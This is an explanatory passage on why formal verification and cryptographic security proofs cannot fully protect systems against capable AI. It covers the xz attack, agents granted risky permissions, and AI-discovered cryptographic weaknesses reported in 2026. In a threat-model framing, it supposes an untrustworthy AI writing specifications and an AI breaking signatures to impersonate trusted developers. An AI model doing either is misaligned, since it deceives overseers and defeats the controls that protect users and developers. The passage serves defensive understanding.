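| The program never writes outside its buffer | It sends private data to anyone who asks in the right format |
| The program does exactly what its specification requires | The specification contains a mistake, or an untrustworthy AI wrote it |
| The program is secure on an idealized processor | The real processor behaves differently |
| Only someone with the secret key can change the settings | The key's owner is deceived, or an attacker can forge the key's signature |

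Verified code can also be compromised through the software around it. In the xz attack, malicious code from a compression library ran inside the login service, so a proof about the login service's own source code would not have ruled it out. A developer could realistically verify a small program that controls access to model weights, but not everything an AI might attack.

A proof also doesn't limit the permissions that people grant. If a hospital lets an agent switch off equipment, verified software will correctly carry out the agent's command to do so.

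### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Many security proofs assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be very hard. A cryptographer can prove that forging a certain kind of digital signature would require solving a problem like this. Usually no one has proved that the problem itself is hard, and the evidence is that many years of attempts to solve it have failed.

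On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that some of those assumptions were unsafe. Each company had been testing models it had not yet released, and each discovered independently that some of the encryption and signature methods used online are weaker than people had believed. The problem lies in the mathematics behind these methods, so it has been there from the start. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

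A proof that relied on one of the affected assumptions would still be logically valid. It would show that a system is secure if a certain problem is hard, but the problem would be easier than people had believed. Neither a person nor a machine would discover this by rechecking the proof.

Signatures and encryption protect software updates, logins and connections between computers. An AI that could break them might impersonate a trusted developer without exploiting a software flaw or deceiving anyone. The discovery supports the view that more capable systems will find what defenders have missed, even in methods that experts had studied closely. It also shows the value of finding weaknesses before attackers do. Because the people running the models learned what the models had found, the companies were able to report the weaknesses to the US government and restrict access to the findings, which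 gave defenders time to respond.

The repair is much slower than installing a length check. Every program and device that uses an affected method has to switch to another, usually together with whatever it communicates with. On December 2, Anthropic, OpenAI and six other large technology companies backed the US government's call for a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved the target date for switching their own systems from several years from now to the first half of 2027. Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded.

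The replacements are NIST standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them, but they still depend on assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, another signature method designed for this purpose, and had found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

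Green was optimistic about the July results because the internet was already changing its cryptography. Willison (2026) quotes Green as saying that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. Methods that survive the new scrutiny would deserve more confidence than the old ones did. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which such methods depend, which would leave nothing suitable to switch to.
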